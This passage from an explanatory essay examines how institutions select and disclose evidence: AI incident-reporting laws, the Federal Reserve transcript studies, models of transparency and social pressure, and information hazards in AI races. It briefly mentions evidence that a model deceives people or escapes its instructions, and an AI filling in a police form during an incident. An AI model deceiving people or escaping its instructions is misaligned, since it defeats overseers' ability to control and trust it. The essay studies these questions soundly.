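California counts an incident as critical mainly when it involves death, injury or a sharply higher risk of catastrophe, so its law almost certainly doesn't cover the murder tip, which was false and was caught by a spam filter. Even if the law did cover it, the nine days between discovery and notification would meet California's deadline, though they would miss New York's. California's deadline also runs from discovery, so it wouldn't limit the 72 days before that. A developer that monitors its models less closely will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer deadlines to meet.

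The laws also don't stop a company from testing 27 variants on a leaderboard and announcing only the best score, since a ranking for helpful conversation has little to do with catastrophic risk. They don't require a developer to run any particular safety test, either. Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of remedy, and only one, compulsory experiments, directly targets evidence that a company would rather not produce.

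Fines are small compared with large developers' revenue. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and the heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company at that threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. Bad publicity or the loss of a government contract would probably deter it more.

### Reasons for keeping results private

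Developers give reasons for withholding evidence that would apply even if their goals matched everyone else's. Readers can check whether a reason covers everything the company left out, and whether the company also withholds flattering results for the same reason.

Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its October report to avoid exposing flaws in their systems, and because the organisations had asked it to. The security reason is good while a flaw remains unfixed, but it weakens afterwards. It was also weak for the police site, where Claude had only filled in a public form, and the police chose to identify themselves.

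*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that detailed results can teach people how to do harm. That risk justifies withholding the method but seldom the finding. For example, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and reported what some of the searches had cost, without publishing instructions for exploiting the flaws. A developer can usually summarise embarrassing results as safely as impressive ones.

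AI developers may withhold some information to protect trade secrets. A rival could copy a training method or learn from a list of data sources, and investors might then pay for less research. A rival would have less obvious use for knowing how many variants a company had tried on a leaderboard, or how many safety tests it had run and failed.

The same 2023 paper also warns that a developer who learns it is falling behind may cut corners on safety to catch up. This is the best argument for keeping some capability results from rivals, and a regulator who shared the public's goals might accept it. The argument applies much less to evidence that a model deceives people or escapes its instructions, which the paper recommends that developers report to each other promptly.

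None of these reasons requires keeping results from everyone. A company can show an auditor or regulator the full record in confidence and publish a shortened version. California's law lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, so readers know that something is missing. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

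## Publishing the Federal Reserve's transcripts and the case for open information

A disclosure rule can change evidence as well as reveal it, because people may speak differently when they know outsiders will read what they say. This happened almost by accident in 1993 at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

The Fed's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee, has 19 members: seven governors and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. It meets eight times a year. From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff recorded over them but kept typed transcripts. Most members learned this in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. From then on, members expected outsiders to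 read every word eventually, although the Fed didn't formally commit to this until 1995.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publishing the transcripts would stifle discussion and leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Supporters of openness expected members to prepare better. Both predictions assume that a member wants outsiders to think her competent, perhaps because her next job depends on it. She can appear competent by knowing more or by avoiding remarks that might look foolish later.

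### What members did once they knew

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it, using the 19 members serving at the time. In the two main parts of each meeting, members give prepared views on the economy and then discuss what to do, starting from the chairman's proposal. The researchers counted words, questions and numbers, and tracked what each member talked about with a program that sorts vocabulary into 40 recurring topics.

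A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because the economy also changed, and because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. The right-hand column shows how much more each measure changed for a member with 20 fewer years at the Fed, as a percentage of the earlier average for all members.

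| Measure | Change for all members | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers quoted, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Predicted chance of agreeing with Greenspan | No clear change | +3.5% |

Members came with more data, and newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in their prepared remarks. But in the policy discussion, members asked fewer questions and gave longer speeches, and newcomers kept to a narrower set of topics. When the researchers pretended the change had happened in 1990, they found almost none of these effects.

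The evidence on disagreement is more mixed. Members rarely dissent in formal votes, so the economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts and recorded whether each member spoke against Greenspan's proposal. The chair's view is a natural benchmark because the final decision has followed it much more closely than any other member's, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used such records from 72 meetings and found that members voiced less dissent after 1993.

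Hansen and colleagues instead predicted dissent from the topics a member discussed. By that measure, dissent didn't clearly change on average, though it fell among newcomers compared with veterans. The same comparison using Meade's records pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. The loss of back-and-forth discussion is therefore better established than the loss of dissent.

Some of the argument may have moved from the meetings to private talks beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But Hansen and colleagues' main results were stronger when they left out the governors, so private talks in Washington don't seem to explain the results.

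### Did the committee decide better?

To judge the overall effect, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by how closely the topics that member raised matched what other members discussed later. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12% more than veterans', depending on the measure of similarity. The researchers conclude that better preparation outweighed conformity. But a newcomer who had learned to talk about whatever already interested Greenspan would also score well, so the measure can't fully separate influence from imitation.

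In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) modeled members' preferences, knowledge and concern for reputation to estimate how often they recommended the right policy between 1970 and 2008. They found that publishing the transcripts improved recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms, with a net gain for someone who minds both kinds of error equally.

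In their model, the gain comes mainly from members suppressing their own leanings towards high or low interest rates to look competent and unbiased. Less dissent can therefore mean that members are hiding useful doubts, or hiding a bias that would have made their advice worse. Counting disagreements can't distinguish the two, and Iaryczower and colleagues can do so only by assuming a good deal about how members think.

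### Showing the advice or showing the result

Prat, one of the researchers, had already explained in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) why publishing what experts say can backfire. The paper distinguishes revealing an expert's action from revealing its consequence.

His numerical example can be recast as an economist warning a client about recessions. A recession comes in half of all years. Half of economists are good and half are bad, and neither she nor the client knows which she is. A bad economist's private forecast is no better than a coin toss. A good one always foresees a recession, but in years without one, her private forecast is also a coin toss.

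If she reports her forecast honestly and the client sees both the advice and what happens, the client's belief that she is good will be:

| Her advice | If a recession comes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Recession" | 67% | 50% |
| "No recession" | 0% | 50% |

Predicting a recession sometimes makes the adviser look better and never makes her look worse, so she predicts one every year, whatever she actually expects. The client gets the right advice half the time and learns nothing about her ability.

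Now suppose the client sees only whether the economist's advice was right. His belief that she is good rises to 60% if it was and falls to 33% if it wasn't. She does best by following her forecast, which is right five times in eight. The client gets better advice and learns more about her.

Prat shows that revealing the consequences of an expert's actions helps the client, but revealing the actions themselves harms the client when one kind of forecast makes the expert look much smarter than the other. Investors are in a similar position when they see a fund's returns but only occasionally its holdings. Fund managers sometimes change their holdings to look better just before they must disclose them.

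Anyone can already look up inflation and unemployment, so the Fed's transcripts mostly reveal actions, such as who argued for what. Because those outcomes follow from a joint decision, outsiders without the transcripts can judge the committee but can't tell which members gave it good advice.

### Why openness might be the default

The case for an open information norm holds even if openness doesn't always improve discussion, because a receiver can correct for a filter only if he knows about it. The curator who benefits from the filter usually knows far more about it than the receiver does. If the curator has to give a reason for every withheld record, the receiver no longer has to discover the gaps himself.

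Such a norm also makes silence more informative. Suppose one organisation in ten has a bad result and hides it. If 60% of the others also publish nothing out of habit, about 16% of the silent organisations are hiding a bad result. If the norm cuts that 60% to 5%, the share rises to about 69%, even though the organisations with bad results behave the same way in both cases.

John Stuart Mill gave an older argument in *On Liberty* (1859), that we can be confident of an opinion only if others have "complete liberty of contradicting and disproving" it. This seems too strong, since a belief might rest on excellent evidence even if people aren't allowed to dispute it. In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, Joshi reconstructs Mill's argument as one about the evidence we haven't seen.

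In Joshi's example, three engineers look after a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know the same two reasons to think it will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break: heavy rain, a faulty spillway or a badly maintained outlet pipe. All the reasons carry equal weight. Each engineer counts two reasons against one and concludes that the dam is safe, although together they know three reasons to think it will break and only two to think it will hold. None of them speaks up, because casting doubt on the dam is unpopular.

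An engineer who knows about this pressure should be less confident than her own evidence suggests, because her colleagues may be keeping quiet as well. Joshi compares her to someone who draws eight blue marbles and two red ones from the top of a jar, then learns that the red ones are heavier and tend to sink. Pressure can also stop people from looking for contrary evidence. Einstein, for example, might have worked on something else if questioning Newton's physics had ended careers.

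One objection is that people reason badly, so social pressure is useful for stopping the spread of falsehoods. It sometimes is, but only if the people applying it can tell good evidence from bad, and someone who hears only the surviving evidence has little way to check whether they did. Joshi accepts that an opposing force could restore the balance, as a magnet above the jar might lift heavy marbles containing iron, but you would need to know how strong both forces were to rely on that.

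### What can be wrong with true evidence

Several recent philosophers have tried to explain why controlling someone's evidence can be objectionable even when all of it is true. In *On Epistemic Domination*, published on the Blog of the APA, Keith Harris uses "epistemic domination" to mean an imbalance in people's ability to control each other's evidence, whether or not anyone uses that ability. Parents have this kind of power over young children, as do authoritarian states over their subjects.

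Domination in this sense isn't always bad, because parents and teachers often use it well. Some of it is unavoidable, since specialists control much of the evidence in their fields. Harris thinks that making science more transparent, and showing that scientists have differing interests, would reduce the suspicion this control causes. Openness can therefore help an honest curator as well as the receiver.

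Miller (2022), in *Media Power Through Epistemic Funnels*, argues that such control harms a person's reasoning. Someone who gets most of their information on a subject from one company is in an "epistemic funnel". This gives the company "skewing power", the ability to change the person's beliefs by leaving out one side of an unsettled question. Skewing power undermines the person's ability to form justified beliefs, whereas coercion prevents them from carrying out their plans. Its strength depends on how closed the funnel is, how easily the person is swayed, what constrains the company, and how visible its choices are. Miller proposes giving people a wider mix of sources.

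Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, describes a case in which nobody withholds any evidence. It works like the prosecutor's problem, but the decision is whether to endorse a war rather than whether to convict. Citizens start out 30% confident that the war is just, and an honest public experiment leads them to endorse 60% of such wars.

Thorstad calls this "exploitative informing". Only the government can choose the experiment, and it does so only to change what citizens do. It also keeps the whole benefit, because the citizens, like the judge, decide no better on average than they would have without the evidence. They decide no worse either, but they could have learned much more from a different experiment, and they had no say in which one the government ran.

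This example shows a limit of open information norms. The experiment's design and results are already public, so more disclosure would change nothing. Thorstad's answer is competition, so that the government no longer decides alone what evidence people get. But Harris points out that when powerful parties compete to control the evidence, people may hear so many conflicting things that they no longer know whom to trust.

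### Open facts and punished reports

Evidence can also be skewed when no single curator controls it and nothing is secret. Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes an imaginary society split between Blues and Greens. A third of facts seem to support the Blues, a third seem to support the Greens, and a third support neither. Anyone may look at any fact, but in a Green city, people who report more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones lose friends and promotions.

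Suppose nine facts bear on a decision, three of each kind. Davis measures the quality of the decision by the entropy of the facts people discuss, which is highest when every fact gets equal attention:

| Who reports | What people hear about | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|
| People free to report everything | All nine facts equally | 3.17 |
| Honest people avoiding punishment | All nine, but each Blue fact a third as often | 3.03 |
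| Green partisans | Only the Green and neutral facts | 2.58 |

Honest people do much better than partisans because each of them has room to mention one Blue fact, and they don't all pick the same one. But the measure probably understates the harm, because it reflects how evenly people discuss the facts and not whether they all lean the same way. In the middle row, only one in seven mentions is of a Blue fact, when it should be one in three. A listener who took the mentions at face value would think the Greens had a much stronger case than they do.

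Opening more records wouldn't fix this, because the records were always open. Davis suggests that people who avoid certain facts should at least tell others that they do, so that listeners can correct for the omissions. That may be risky too, because admitting that you avoid a subject can bring the same punishment as discussing it.

### When checking and disclosure backfire

A curator may respond to easier fact-checking by saying less, even though easier checking should help receivers. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) models a curator who addresses a large audience and can't lie about anything checkable. Each person then decides whether checking is worth the effort. The main result is that the curator's best public message becomes less informative as checking gets easier. If checking becomes easier still, the curator turns to falsifying results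 and finally to repression.

Lukyanov and Safaryan explain that bold claims attract scrutiny, so the curator keeps things vague. But in their own formula, people gain most from checking when they are about 50% sure, so a vague message should attract more checking. The result therefore needs some caution. It also conflicts with earlier models of a single receiver, where a curator may reveal more to make checking unnecessary. Even if Lukyanov and Safaryan are right, people who check still learn the truth, so the vagueness harms those who rely on the public message alone.

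Disclosure can also bias evidence as it is produced. *A model of public opinion management* (Patacconi and Vikander, 2014) describes a government that favours a policy, such as a war, and asks an agency to report on it. The public may protest if the government goes ahead. If the public will see the report, the government has a reason to staff the agency with people who favour the policy, whereas bias in a secret report would only mislead the government itself.

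Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start and an honest favourable finding is right 80% of the time. If the agency turns a quarter of unfavourable findings into favourable ones, a favourable finding should raise anyone's confidence only to 68%. The government sees the same distorted report as the public, so it loses information too.

Secrecy is still never the public's best choice in this model, because making the agency independent removes the bias too, while still letting the public see the report. But the public sometimes does better with a biased agency. A government that knows its favourable reports are unreliable is more reluctant to act on them, which suits a public that is less keen on the policy than the government is. This depends on the government understanding the bias it has created, because it would lose that caution if it came to believe its own reports.

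### Information that is dangerous to share

Even honest openness can do harm if someone misuses the information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for information whose spread increases the expected harm to society. Instructions for making a weapon are an obvious example, but it can also be hazardous to know how far ahead or behind a rival is.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) begins with a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Each developer has some level of capability and can give up part of it to make its system safer. The developer with the most capability left wins, and the chance that its system causes no disaster equals the amount it gave up. If a rival gives up nothing, a developer with a lead of 0.6 can give up just under 0.6 and still win, which leaves about a 40% chance of disaster.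 With a lead of 0.1, the chance is about 90%. When rivalry is intense enough, the race becomes more dangerous as developers learn more about each other's capabilities.

Emery and colleagues change the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In their version, a developer who is a little ahead is only somewhat more likely to win. Publishing capabilities then has two opposing effects:

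- Developers who discover that they are far apart compete less and spend more on safety.
- Developers who discover that they are close cut corners to get ahead.

If a small lead almost decides the race, the second effect is stronger, and disaster is more likely with openness than when each developer knows only its own capability. If luck matters more, the first effect is usually stronger and openness makes the race safer. Risk also rises when the losers' systems can cause a disaster, partly because each developer relies on the others to be careful.

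These results come from a preliminary draft about a race between two developers, so they can't settle how open real companies should be. But they do narrow the case for keeping capability results from rivals, because the danger of sharing them depends on how decisive the race is, and a company that wants secrecy has an interest in exaggerating that.

### What to open, to whom and when

Institutions that are open by default can still choose what to publish. Results and methods are usually safer to publish than the remarks people make while deciding. Revealing an outcome doesn't push an expert towards the smart-sounding answer, and a list of every study attempted, as in trial registration, lets readers see what is missing. For meetings, one compromise is to publish the prepared statements, where the Fed's members improved, and keep some of the looser discussion private. Members could then save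 their real arguments for the private part, which would make the public record less useful.

The Fed may change its own practice. Kevin Warsh reviewed the Bank of England's openness in 2014, and Meade expects him to seek freer debate at the Fed's meetings (Hays, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*).

The audience can be smaller than the public, as when an AI developer shows its full record only to an auditor. The auditor needs to be independent of the curator for the same reason that the agency does in Patacconi and Vikander's model.

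Delay is useful when information becomes less harmful with time. Prat mentions a proposal to let investment funds disclose their holdings about sixty days late, so that competitors couldn't copy their trades. The Fed's five-year delay keeps transcripts from moving markets, but members evidently still worry about their reputations. A longer delay might free them to speak, but also let some leave office before anyone could hold them to account.

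The curator shouldn't have the final say on exceptions. Greenspan was evasive when Congress first asked about the transcripts, and the Fed agreed to publish them only under pressure. Courts can sometimes decide instead. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the US Supreme Court accepted that presidents need confidential advice but still ordered Richard Nixon to hand over his tapes.
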